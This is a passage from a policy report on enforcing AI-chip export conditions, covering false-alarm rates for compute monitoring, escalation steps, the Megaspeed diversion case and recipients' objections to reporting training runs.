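When a report is missing, the authority has nothing to compare. The condition of sale should therefore require recipients to report even when they have nothing to declare, as BIS's 2024 proposal would have done for seven quarters after a notice. The authority could then treat failure to report by the deadline as a breach, without guessing whether a training run took place.

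### How many alarms would be real

Suppose an authority classifies the work at 200 sites every day, and the classifier raises one false alarm per 1,000 site-days, roughly the power-rhythm tracker's rate in simulation.

- Site-days in a year: 200 × 365 = 73,000
- False alarms: 73,000 ÷ 1,000 = 73
- Real cases: one a year, which the classifier catches 95 per cent of the time with a single alarm, or 0.95 true alarms
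- Share of alarms that are true: 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 73) ≈ 1.3 per cent, or 1 in 78

An authority that halted shipments at every alarm would be wrong 77 times out of 78. If it first ran a second check on each alarm, which also catches 95 per cent of real cases and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of false alarms, about 0.73 false alarms and 0.90 true ones would remain each year. About 55 per cent of the alarms that passed both checks would be true.

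This improvement depends above all on the follow-up check being independent, so that whatever caused the classifier's error does not also make the check more likely to fail. A long batch of prompt reading can look like training in both power-meter readings and chip telemetry, so using one to confirm the other would add little. Customers' request logs are a better follow-up because heavy chip use does not create false records of customer requests. The table changes one assumption at a time.

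| Change to the example | Chance that a twice-confirmed alarm is true |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| One false alarm in ten has a cause that always fools the follow-up check too | 10% |
| Half of false alarms have such a cause | 2% |
| The classifier raises ten false alarms per 1,000 site-days | 11% |
| A good disguise cuts the follow-up check's detection to 50% | 39% |
| One real case every ten years | 11% |
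| Ten real cases a year | 93% |

The authority can't calculate this percentage for its own alarms because nobody knows the true number of cases. It can measure the false-alarm rate by recording how each enquiry ends.

The example also assumes the classifier has only one chance to catch each real case, whereas a hidden run lasting 58 days would give it many. If false alarms fell at random, the same site would raise them on two consecutive days only about once in 14 years. But one company that runs test questions through its models every weeknight could produce all 73 false alarms, and waiting for a repeat would then make that honest site look guiltier. Once an inspector has confirmed the cause, the authority can add that job to the site's declared work.

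Even a 1-in-78 chance that an alarm is real justifies a short letter. At this rate the authority would send about six letters a month, and one or two cases a year would need more than a letter.

### An order of response

The cheapest steps should come first, since most recipients who receive a question will have done nothing wrong. The deadlines below are suggestions.

| Step | What the authority does | Time | Support in US law in December 2026 |
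|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Sends the figures that disagree and asks why | 14 days | No general duty on a foreign recipient to answer; BIS can write one into a licence |
| Records | Asks for job logs, power readings by hall, repair returns and customers' bills | 30 days | Export rules require parties to a sale to keep its records for five years and produce them on request, but do not cover job logs |
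| Sampled re-running | Repeats random parts of the disputed work | One to three months | None without a licence condition or contract |
| Visit | Checks serial numbers drawn at random from sales records | Within 60 days of the question | Needs the consent of the host government |
| Halt | Stops further chips, parts and support | Until the recipient resolves the case | Refused or suspended licences, "is informed" letters, Entity List |

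If chips may be missing, the visit should come before re-running, because repeating a computation can't show whether chips have left the building. Delaying the visit would also give the owner time to borrow replacements.

If a report is still missing 30 days after the deadline, the authority could automatically hold the next shipment until the report arrives. The authority would not have to prove anything about training, and the recipient could end the hold at any time by filing the report.

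#### Questions, records and visits

BIS's 2024 proposal would have set deadlines for answering its questions and correcting the answers, but it covered only US companies and never took effect. For foreign data centres, the nearest substitute is the November 2026 rule, which presumes that a supplier knows of a restricted use if the data centre won't answer. This can discourage further sales to the data centre, but it doesn't require the data centre to tell BIS anything.

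Making false statements to BIS in an export matter is an offence. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the civil penalty can reach $300,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. On a sale of 10,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with the $10,000 fine that enforces the domestic survey. BIS would still have to collect the penalty from a company that might have no assets in the United States.

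A visit abroad is usually a post-shipment verification, which CBS News' *Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months* (2026) describes as a check on whether goods reached their declared recipient. These checks are voluntary, but under a policy that BIS announced in October 2022, if a foreign government blocked a check for 60 days, BIS could add the company being checked to the Unverified List, which ends licence exemptions. After another 60 days, BIS could start moving the company to the Entity List.

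#### Stopping further supply

An "is informed" letter is the quickest of the formal tools. BIS tells a named supplier that it needs a licence for a particular product, destination or customer because of the risk of a forbidden use or diversion. BIS doesn't need to consult the public or publish the letter. Nvidia received one in August 2022 for sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. Epoch AI records that in April 2025 the department imposed a similar requirement on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. A letter binds only the companies that receive it, so a customer can try a server maker that hasn't received one.

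Where a sale already needs a licence, BIS can refuse, suspend or revoke the licence. How readily it refuses depends on the review policy. In January 2026, BIS moved certain chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, which allows it to ask about a doubtful report.

The Entity List is the most severe of these measures. According to the Federal Register, officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, with the Treasury where appropriate, decide who goes on it. A listing imposes extra licence requirements and removes most exemptions. The officials can list a company without finding that it broke a rule, as long as they have reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that it is involved in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A false or missing report could count towards that standard,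 but it would not lead to a listing by itself.

The recipient should also have a way to correct its own mistakes. BIS already invites voluntary disclosures, and Holland & Knight notes that the November rule urges companies that read an earlier restriction too narrowly to make them. A reporting condition could let a recipient amend a past report without penalty until the authority sends its first question.

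### Leverage before and after delivery

Before delivery, a supplier can withhold the chips until the buyer explains a missing or inconsistent report. After installation, the supplier no longer has that option, and the chips work equally well whether or not the owner files reports. US law still applies to them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, describes the controls as following the hardware "in perpetuity", so that an operator can be liable for what its tenants do. But American officials can't remove servers from a building in Johor, so enforcement there depends on the Malaysian government or on withholding something the owner still wants.

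#### Staged deliveries

Staged deliveries hold back part of the order. Suppose the example data centre receives its 50,000 H100s in five batches of 10,000, 90 days apart, and the authority clears each quarter's report before the next batch leaves. If the owner secretly trained on every chip from the first day, at 40 per cent utilisation, the run would reach 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the third delivery and pass 10²⁶ a week later. Withholding the third batch would delay the run by only four days, because the owner could finish it on the 20,000 chips it already had.

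In that case, the owner risks losing the other 30,000 chips. A designer who also wants time to react can make the early batches smaller. If the first two batches had 5,000 chips each, the owner could have done only 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the third delivery, and two reports would have come due.

After the last batch is delivered, leverage over a buyer depends on whether it wants to buy more chips. Newer chips do far more computing for the same electricity, so a large operator will probably want to upgrade within a few years. The threat of being refused future chips won't sway a front company that plans only one purchase.

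#### Parts and software

Withholding spare parts works slowly. If 5 per cent of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, the example data centre would still have about 43,000 working chips after three years, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 68 days. The owner could also use some of its chips as spares.

Withholding software support has a similar weakness, because installed drivers keep working without updates. Nvidia argued in November 2025 that building data centres from smuggled products makes no technical or economic sense, and said it gives no support or repairs for restricted products, according to a statement reproduced by techyes. Yet the Shanghai filings that Bloomberg reviewed show that a bank lent 96 million yuan against a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for sale to China, so at least one lender thought such equipment was worth having without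 Nvidia's help. A supplier would have much more power after delivery if chips needed regular permission to keep running, but none of the H100s in the example work that way.

#### Suppliers, landlords and host governments

Private contracts can supply some of the missing leverage. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* (2026) reports that Nvidia requires its cloud partners to share some information about their customers and limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, requires written promises against diversion, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). In November 2026 it traced servers reportedly found in Shanghai to an unnamed Malaysian customer and said it would stop shipments if the customer had broken its promise.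 Gigabyte believed it had sent that customer more equipment since. Stopping future shipments was its only remedy for the servers already in Shanghai.

Landlords and host governments can act against installed chips by withdrawing space and power. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*, reports that Malaysia's investment authority would advise operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies that the United States had just blacklisted. Eviction makes chips harder to check, however, because an inspector who knew where they were must then find out where they went.

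### Megaspeed and its Malaysian unit

The seven listings followed a long dispute over how many chips a recipient had and where they were. Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, and its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix bought large quantities of Nvidia hardware for data centres in South-East Asia. No government had charged either company by December 2026, according to The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?*, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

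#### What the allegations rest on

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including 136,000 chips, from 2023 to November 2025, based on Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by Big Trade Data. More than half of the chips were Blackwells, but Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand of those on their visits. These figures appear in Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. US officials had also noticed that imports exceeded the capacity of the data centres Megaspeed disclosed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*.

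A rough power calculation supports the same conclusion. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reports that 68.4 megawatts were set aside for Megaspeed at its largest site. That could run 49,000 to 62,000 H100s, depending on whether the figure includes cooling, or fewer Blackwell chips. Most of the imports must have been at other sites, in storage or somewhere unknown.

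There is some evidence for each of those possibilities. When US officials visited a Speedmatrix data centre in September 2024, they found some chips still in boxes and suspected that these might go to China, but had no firm proof, according to UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, a Chinese-language summary of New York Times reporting. CBS News cites a later New York Times report that the chips stayed in Malaysia and Chinese customers rented them remotely. Megaspeed had signed such an agreement with a unit of Alibaba in 2024, when the US government allowed it. Bloomberg found restricted hardware at a Shanghai site linked to Megaspeed's former chief executive, but has no evidence that Megaspeed sent it there.

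#### What the authorities have established

Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department quoted in The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. US agents then made an on-site check with Singaporean officers and interviewed the chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments have not published what the check found.

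In February 2025, Singapore had begun its own inquiry into whether companies made false declarations about servers that passed through the city to Malaysia. CNA's *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore* (2026) reports that police found insufficient evidence that the chief executive committed an offence over those declarations, but warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role. The company and six other people remain under investigation. Singapore needed records from the supplier and from other countries, and its government says the US company Supermicro, which made the servers, gave only limited cooperation.

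Malaysia has not announced any finding. Its trade minister told Reuters that if Speedmatrix bought chips for its own data centres, he did not see which law he could use to investigate. Importing the chips required no permit, and operators did not have to name their customers.

In December 2025 Megaspeed said that reviews by BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit* (2026). The ministry replied in November 2026 that its visits were routine monitoring and had not cleared anyone, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (2026). After each visit, an authority should give the recipient a written note of the serial numbers inspectors checked and the questions they left open, so that neither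 side can later overstate what the visit established.

#### The sanction and the reply

Commerce put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the on-site check. It cited a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion, which is the standard for listing but does not mean it found that diversion took place. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) notes that the department had made no additions to the list since October 2025, and quotes a senator asking why this case took so long.

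The practical effect of listing Megaspeed is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that it changes almost nothing, because Commerce left out a designation that extends a listing to foreign-made chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that other rules already cover advanced chips made abroad, and that a listed company's licence applications now face a presumption of denial. The second view seems more accurate for AI chips. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed long before the listing, but trade records show Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary importing Nvidia hardware from server makers into 2026. Some of that equipment may already have been on order, but supply evidently doesn't end at once when the chip maker stops selling.

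Megaspeed says it runs a lawful business, complies with US export controls and has cooperated with US inspections. It has hired a US law firm to count its chips and verify its compliance. The count would be more persuasive if the firm took its list of serial numbers from suppliers' invoices instead of from Megaspeed, and let investigators choose which chips to inspect.

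## Why recipients resist, and which terms answer them

Recipients with nothing to hide may still object to reporting their training runs. No government is known to have imposed this exact condition, so evidence of resistance comes from related disputes. In 2024 American trade associations asked BIS to change its proposed reporting rule, and in 2025 chip makers opposed the Diffusion Rule. That summer China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about whether someone could track its chips or switch them off. Since November 2026, governments and data centre operators in South-East Asia have been responding to the rule on remote access.

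### Trade secrets

A competitor could learn a lot from the earlier specimen report. The run took 35,000 chips for 90 days, which would cost about $151 million at $2 per chip-hour. Dividing the declared amount of training text by the declared model size gives 72 tokens per parameter, a design choice that many companies keep secret. A competitor that saw the notice before the run could also guess when a new product would appear.

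American companies worried that their reports could become public or be stolen, even though their own government would have held the data. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), filed for a trade association of computer and internet companies, asked BIS to exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. It also objected to filing by email. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, cited "recent breaches affecting government-held information" and pointed out that if a company emails an encrypted file and then the password, anyone who breaks into the inbox gets both.

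A foreign recipient has more to fear, because BIS belongs to a government that promotes the recipient's American competitors.

Officials can answer that much of this information is already public. This is a fairly good reply for site capacity and finished runs. Epoch AI publishes estimates of the capacity of large sites, and DeepSeek published the parameters, tokens and chip-hours for its V3 model after training it. The reply is weak for planned runs, because a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show what its owner will train next.

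An authority could reduce the harm by accepting a range in the advance notice, such as "between 1 and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, starting in the first quarter". It should still ask for exact figures after the run, because it can credit an owner only with the bottom of a range when it accounts for compute. A run near the top of the example range would otherwise leave about two-thirds of its chip-hours unexplained.

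### Customers' names

Data centre operators may have promised not to name their customers, and some don't know who the users are. Such promises are one reason Malaysia's trade ministry lacked details of operators' China-based customers in November 2026. Identifying users is hardest for colocation companies, which provide the building, power and cooling for other companies' servers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said they may have "limited visibility over the ultimate users", according to The Straits Times.

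Confidentiality agreements commonly allow disclosures that the law requires. A Malaysian statute could therefore let operators report, but a condition in an American licence might not, depending on how each contract defines "law". New contracts can include a clause that permits reporting. For colocation, the authority could put the duty on whoever owns the servers and ask the landlord only for the tenants' names and the power each one uses.

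Operators also have to consider who will see their customers' names. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* (2026), distributors have reportedly told customers that they won't sell Nvidia chips to anyone who rents any amount of computing to Chinese businesses. An operator that rents 300 H100s to a Chinese online shop is well below the November rule's licensing threshold, but it could still lose its chip supply if its distributor saw its customer list.

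So reports that name customers should go to an authority, not to the supplier. Tan wants a secure, confidential channel through which officials can identify the affected sites without exposing commercially sensitive information. Such a channel and new contract terms would largely answer this objection for future customers. The objection would remain for existing contracts, and for colocation companies whose tenants rent out their servers to others.

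### Unequal treatment

A condition on chip exports would make the owner of the example data centre report a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while an American company doing the same run in Texas would have no matching federal duty because the United States dropped its reporting plan. Some state laws cover American developers, but mainly when they release a model.

The November rule has already worsened this grievance by exempting US-headquartered companies from the licences that others need in the five high-risk countries. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* calls the result a "two-tier operating environment" that favours Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The choice of countries is also open to challenge. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries* (2026) notes that BIS did not set out its evidence for calling each one high-risk.

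Some American companies have also complained about unequal treatment. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents US chip makers, said the Diffusion Rule's universal approvals seemed designed to create a "global oligopoly" of a few large cloud companies. It also asked why the rule put NATO members such as Poland and Czechia in a lower tier than other allies.

American officials could reply that they can subpoena a company in Texas or search its premises with a warrant, but in Johor they need Malaysia's consent, so export conditions are their main source of information there. They could add that chips in some countries are more likely to end up with barred buyers. Both points justify extra checks on where chips are and who uses them.

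If the concern is that a very large model may be dangerous, that doesn't justify asking only foreign companies about training, because the danger doesn't depend on where the model's owner is based. Only applying the same reporting duty to domestic companies would remove this objection, since better confidentiality and shorter forms don't address it.

### Safety data in trade talks

Recipients also fear that a government will collect information for safety and then use it to bargain. *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, covers the draft export rule that the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026. Officials were considering making foreign countries invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees before they could receive 200,000 chips or more. Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, said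 such a rule could help stop chips from being diverted to China, but its worldwide scope raised concerns that the government would use it as "negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security".

The department's reply did little to ease that concern. It said it wanted to formalise its approach in the Gulf, where Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had agreed to invest in the United States. The department's reversals in 2026 over the UAE's licence requirement make the concern more credible.

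Training reports would help American negotiators. If the example data centre reported that only 7 per cent of its chip-hours were idle and that it planned a larger run in three months, American officials would know that the buyer needs more chips soon and can't easily wait for better terms.

The confidentiality clause in the Export Control Reform Act limits who outside the government sees a report. But the Secretary of Commerce oversees both BIS and officials who promote American trade, so this objection remains strong unless someone restricts how the department uses the data.

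### Telemetry as a back door

In July 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume sales of its H20 chip to China. About two weeks later, on 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned the company to explain what it called back-door risks in the chip. George Chen notes in *For Nvidia* (2025) that the summons also came days after US-China trade talks in Stockholm, so bargaining may have influenced the timing.

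The regulator gave two reasons for suspicion, according to the translation of its statement in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts had said that the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was already mature. The first reason refers to a bipartisan bill of May 2025, according to heise's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025). The statement does not describe any flaw found in an H20. Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips have no back doors that would "give anyone a remote way to access or control them", according to Fortune (2025).

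Nobody has published evidence that the H20 had a back door, but the fear behind the complaint is reasonable because Americans do propose such functions. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, an essay on rebuilding.tech by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests chips that lose performance if someone takes them to a forbidden country or uses them for barred training. One method would be to revoke a chip's operating licence.

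The answer to recipients' objections depends on what the equipment can do. If it can slow or stop a chip, whoever holds the keys to that function has power over the owner's business, and a promise not to use that power is weak reassurance. Equipment that only takes readings is easier to accept. A meter on a power cable, for example, has no connection through which it could send the chip a command.

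Location checks also reveal little about the recipient. A server sends a short message to the chip and times the answer. According to Burga, this places the chip only within an area tens to hundreds of miles across and reveals nothing about its work. Detailed power data reveal more, because they show when a company trains and when it is idle, so the recipient would want the data to stay on site and only the result to be sent out.

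These answers might satisfy a Malaysian company, but they are unlikely to satisfy the Chinese government, which would have to trust American hardware. Burga, in turn, would not relax controls on sales to China or Russia in return for such functions, because a determined state might defeat them.

### Cost and delay

Three trade associations called BIS's 2024 estimate of 333 hours a year per company too low, though none gave a figure of its own. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) that reporting would involve the teams that run the computers, build the models and test them, as well as lawyers and the business staff who forecast customers' needs. SIIA was worried about start-ups, and CCIA asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer questions.

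Even if reporting took ten times as long as BIS expected and cost $150 an hour, a company would spend only about $500,000 a year on it, or 0.3 per cent of the cost of the $151 million run in the example. Start-ups that can't afford such runs would not have to file training-run reports, but compute-use reports could burden small cloud companies.

The Chamber wanted one report a year, while CCIA and SIIA would have accepted two. Either schedule would seriously weaken the authority's oversight. With annual reports, a developer that decided on a 58-day run just after filing could finish it ten months before the next report was due. A better way to save work is CCIA's proposal to let a company with nothing new to report confirm that its earlier report still holds. The company would still have to sign a statement each quarter.

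Other objections concern what BIS asks. SIIA warned that a very broad survey could collect more data than officials could easily use. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2024) asked BIS to adjust its reporting requirements so they would not disadvantage developers of open-source models. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, BIS could stop asking who holds them and lose almost nothing, but it would still need notice of the training run.

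Delay matters far more to a recipient than paperwork does. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* quotes Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser to AI companies, who expects new projects by companies with Chinese links to be delayed by months. "If you can't tell a lender when the chips arrive, the financing waits," he said. At $2 per chip-hour, the example data centre would lose $216 million in rent if its chips arrived 90 days late.

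Chip makers objected mainly to the Diffusion Rule's licences and quotas. The Semiconductor Industry Association predicted that buyers would apply early and ask for more chips than they needed, before their country's quota ran out. It doubted that BIS had the staff to run the system. It also showed that partly finished chips could count towards the quota of each country they passed through during manufacture, so that 0.9 million TPP of real capacity would be counted as 2.7 million.

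These problems come from rationing, and a reporting condition without a quota would avoid most of them. It could still cause delays if BIS held each shipment until someone had read the last report. The condition should therefore give BIS a deadline, after which the shipment goes ahead unless officials have asked a question.

### Sovereignty

Governments may also object on principle to one country supervising companies in another. South-East Asian governments have so far argued less about this principle than about the terms. Singapore's government said it doesn't condone companies that use their association with the country to "circumvent or violate the laws of other countries" (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). It is also looking for ways to give Singaporean companies trusted access to chips. Malaysia's trade minister told data-centre operators to follow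 the American rules (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026).

### Who resists least, and what recipients have accepted

American cloud companies have the least reason to resist, since the November rule restricts their competitors more than them. Hendrichs says companies that rent from them are also less affected. He expects the most difficulty for operators with many Chinese customers, and for telephone companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want to own their chips.

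Malaysia has investment at stake with both the United States and China. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Americans were the largest foreign source of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit, while China and Singapore accounted for around 38 billion each. A property consultant in Johor told the newspaper that investors had become more selective but had not left.

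Buyers that want very large numbers of chips have accepted demanding terms. The American government required Saudi Arabia to give government-to-government assurances before buying advanced chips, according to the draft rule that Reuters saw. The reporting terms of the Saudi and UAE deals are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether either country promised to report training runs, or whether any reports go to Washington or stay with the host government.

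The March draft suggests which terms American officials thought other buyers would accept. Even a buyer of fewer than 1,000 chips might have needed a licence unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that prevented them from joining a larger cluster. Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips, such as the owner of the example data centre, would have needed assurances from their government, and sites with up to 200,000 could have expected visits from American officials. A ban on clustering restricts an owner much more than a duty to report what the cluster did. But the department withdrew the draft, so it is evidence of what sellers would ask for, not what buyers would accept.

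Chinese buyers have been slower to accept conditions. Reuters reported in March 2026 that American security requirements were holding up shipments of the H200 and might persuade China not to buy it. Small shipments had begun by the second quarter of Nvidia's financial year but made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Russian-language summary of reporting by The Register. Beijing was also encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips, so the American conditions only partly explain the low sales.

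Recipients have accepted inventories, customer checks, visits and promises between governments when they wanted the chips badly enough, but there is no public example of one agreeing to report regularly on its AI training.

### Terms that could answer the objections

#### Reports to the recipient's own government

Malaysia's trade minister has suggested how this might work, saying of American officials that "they can always check with the government for us to confirm", The Vanguard USA reports. Operators would report to their own government, which would answer questions from BIS. Nobody would have to send trade secrets to Washington, and a local law could override confidentiality agreements.

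BIS would lose a lot of information, because it would depend on the host government's skill and honesty. Malaysia's planned law doesn't cover training runs, and a government that has invested in a local AI company may not want to expose it. Each government would also see only the runs on its own territory. BIS could recover some of the lost information by still collecting the chip inventory and total chip-hours directly, with code numbers in place of customers' names, and by agreeing on joint inspections of a random sample of reports. It could then add up the chip-hours but would still need the host government to identify restricted companies among the customers.

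A neutral body could hold reports from several countries, add up each owner's training runs across those countries, and keep the data away from trade negotiators. No such body exists for AI, and governments would have to agree on who manages it and what its inspectors may see.

#### Yes-or-no answers

An auditor could inspect the records and tell BIS only whether any run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP and whether restricted companies used more than 12 million TPP. This would protect nearly all the trade secrets in the specimen report. Burga and others propose on-chip metering functions that would provide the same answers without an auditor, but some of these functions need years of research.

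The report would lose most of its value to BIS as an early warning. A "no" could mean a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP or no run at all, so BIS could not see a developer approaching the threshold. Officials also could not add up unexplained chip-hours over several quarters, or find a counting error later.

BIS could recover some detail by asking about four thresholds instead of one, for example 10²⁵, 3 × 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶, which would place the largest run in one of five ranges. The condition has to fix the number of questions in advance, because each additional answer could halve the remaining range, and ten could narrow it about a thousandfold.

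#### Limits on use

A clause could limit BIS to using a report to check compliance with the licence, and bar it from showing the report to anyone who negotiates trade or investment. The terms could also include the protections the trade associations requested in 2024: an isolated computer system, strict access controls, an exemption from public-records requests and a secure website for filing.

The authority loses little information under such limits unless they also require it to delete old reports. Deleting reports after a year, for instance, would make it harder to spot a training run that an owner had split across many months. The larger problem is that a recipient can't see what happens inside the Commerce Department. An annual audit by the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, would make the promise more believable, but the recipient would be safer if its own government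 or a neutral body held the data.

#### Equal duties on American companies

This is the only term that would give the authority more information, because it adds the runs of American developers, which include many of the largest. The trade associations that commented in 2024 asked for changes to the proposal but did not reject reporting altogether. Other commenters wanted more reporting. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, filed for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) called for broader quarterly reports, a confidential channel for workers at AI companies and a registry of large groups of chips.

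A domestic duty would need the Defense Production Act or a new law, and President Trump has shown no sign of reviving the reports required by the 2023 order. As a smaller step, BIS could require reports from every large site that receives chips under its export rules, whoever owns it. For American companies in the five high-risk countries, it could add training runs to the monthly shipment reports. Amazon's site in Johor would then have the same duty as a Malaysian competitor's. Sites in the United States would still be exempt, as critics would rightly point out.

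#### Faster licences

Recipients that report could get faster decisions. BIS might promise to decide within 30 days on any buyer with two satisfactory reports, and leave the others in the ordinary queue. For an order of 10,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour, each day saved is worth $480,000 in rent, about as much as a year of reporting would cost in the pessimistic estimate above. Even if profit is only a small fraction of rent, saving several months would more than cover the cost of reporting.

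Burga's essay applies the same principle to hardware. He proposed cutting the Diffusion Rule's licence-free allowance from about 1,700 H100s a year to 200 in countries with a higher risk of smuggling, but keeping the higher figure for chips with approved security functions. He cites as precedent a 2016 change that exempted sensitive data from some export rules if the sender encrypted it well enough. All the big American cloud companies now offer services that meet that standard. BIS has since abolished the chip exemption, but it could include a higher limit for chips with approved security functions in a new one.

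Faster licences give the authority less time to study a report before more chips leave. They also depend on staff that BIS may not have, since Burga calls it chronically underfunded. If BIS missed its own deadlines, recipients would have given up information without getting faster licences in return.

| Term | Objections it answers | What the authority loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the recipient's government | Trade secrets, customers' names, sovereignty | Direct sight of the figures; runs in other countries |
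| Reports to a neutral body | The same, and use in trade talks | Direct sight of the figures |
| Yes-or-no answers | Trade secrets, customers' names, intrusive telemetry | The size and trend of runs; the means to recheck them |
| Limits on use | Use in trade talks | Little, unless it must delete old reports |
| Equal duties | Unequal treatment | Nothing; it gains reports |
| Faster licences | Cost and delay | Time to question a report before more chips leave |

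The terms also conflict if a designer offers them all. If a host government gave only yes-or-no answers, BIS would have nothing to compare with the chips sold, and it would be granting fast licences on a promise that nobody outside the country could test. A recipient that wants faster licences should give chip and chip-hour totals in return.

### Would refusal push buyers to Chinese chips?

The Semiconductor Industry Association argued in 2025 that burdensome rules make the United States look like an unreliable supplier and lead foreign customers to choose other chips, even worse ones. Among the alternative suppliers, American officials worry most about Huawei, the Chinese maker of Ascend AI chips.

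Reports from 2026 suggest that Huawei wants those customers. In June the head of its cloud business in Latin America said the company was considering deploying Ascend chips there (Patrick, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, 2026). In July Huawei was reportedly preparing its first AI chip sales in South Korea for the last quarter of the year (Lillian Chen, *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge*, 2026). In September the Straits Times added Malaysia and Egypt to the list of markets (*Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026).

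Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, gave a less ambitious account soon afterwards. According to ServerNews, he said Huawei could not make enough chips for customers in China, was giving them priority and had no plans to expand abroad for now, though it supplied a few foreign buyers. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese report on the same remarks, says that countries with an urgent need might get limited quantities. Xu also admitted that Huawei's chips are less powerful than imported ones. His statement deserves more weight than the earlier reports because a company competing for foreign customers has no obvious reason to exaggerate its shortages.

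The November rule may make Ascend chips even scarcer outside China. The Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese companies got 24 per cent of their AI computing by renting it abroad and another 22 per cent from smuggled Nvidia chips. If they lose much of this computing, they will want more of Huawei's output. So far they don't seem to have found substitutes quickly. Korea JoongAng Daily cites reports that Moonshot AI gave up a $150 million deal to lease data centre capacity in Indonesia, and that the new limits might delay Zhipu AI's next model into 2027.

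For most recipients outside China, the more likely alternative to owning American chips is renting from an American cloud company. Analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect demand in Malaysia to move towards American customers and operators without links to China. One of them also expects cloud companies to buy from more than one chip supplier, but the alternatives to Nvidia include other American designers, such as AMD. Nvidia has little need to soften its terms, since it forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $130 billion without any data-centre sales to China.

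So a reporting condition would probably not drive many buyers to Huawei in 2027, unless the company's supply grows much faster than Xu expects. The risk is greater later, because Huawei plans new chips for 2027 and 2028, and its chip-design arm says that AI laboratories depend less on Nvidia's CUDA software than they did two years ago, which makes switching easier. Huawei estimates that its Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, but American bans and Beijing's encouragement caused that shift without any reporting condition.

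A designer could watch for Ascend deliveries to large data centres outside China, and for recipients that refuse American chips and cite reporting as the reason. No such refusal is publicly known yet. If refusals appear, the authority could drop the most sensitive questions before it shortens the chip and chip-hour accounts, since a buyer choosing between suppliers will probably mind an inventory less than a description of its next model.
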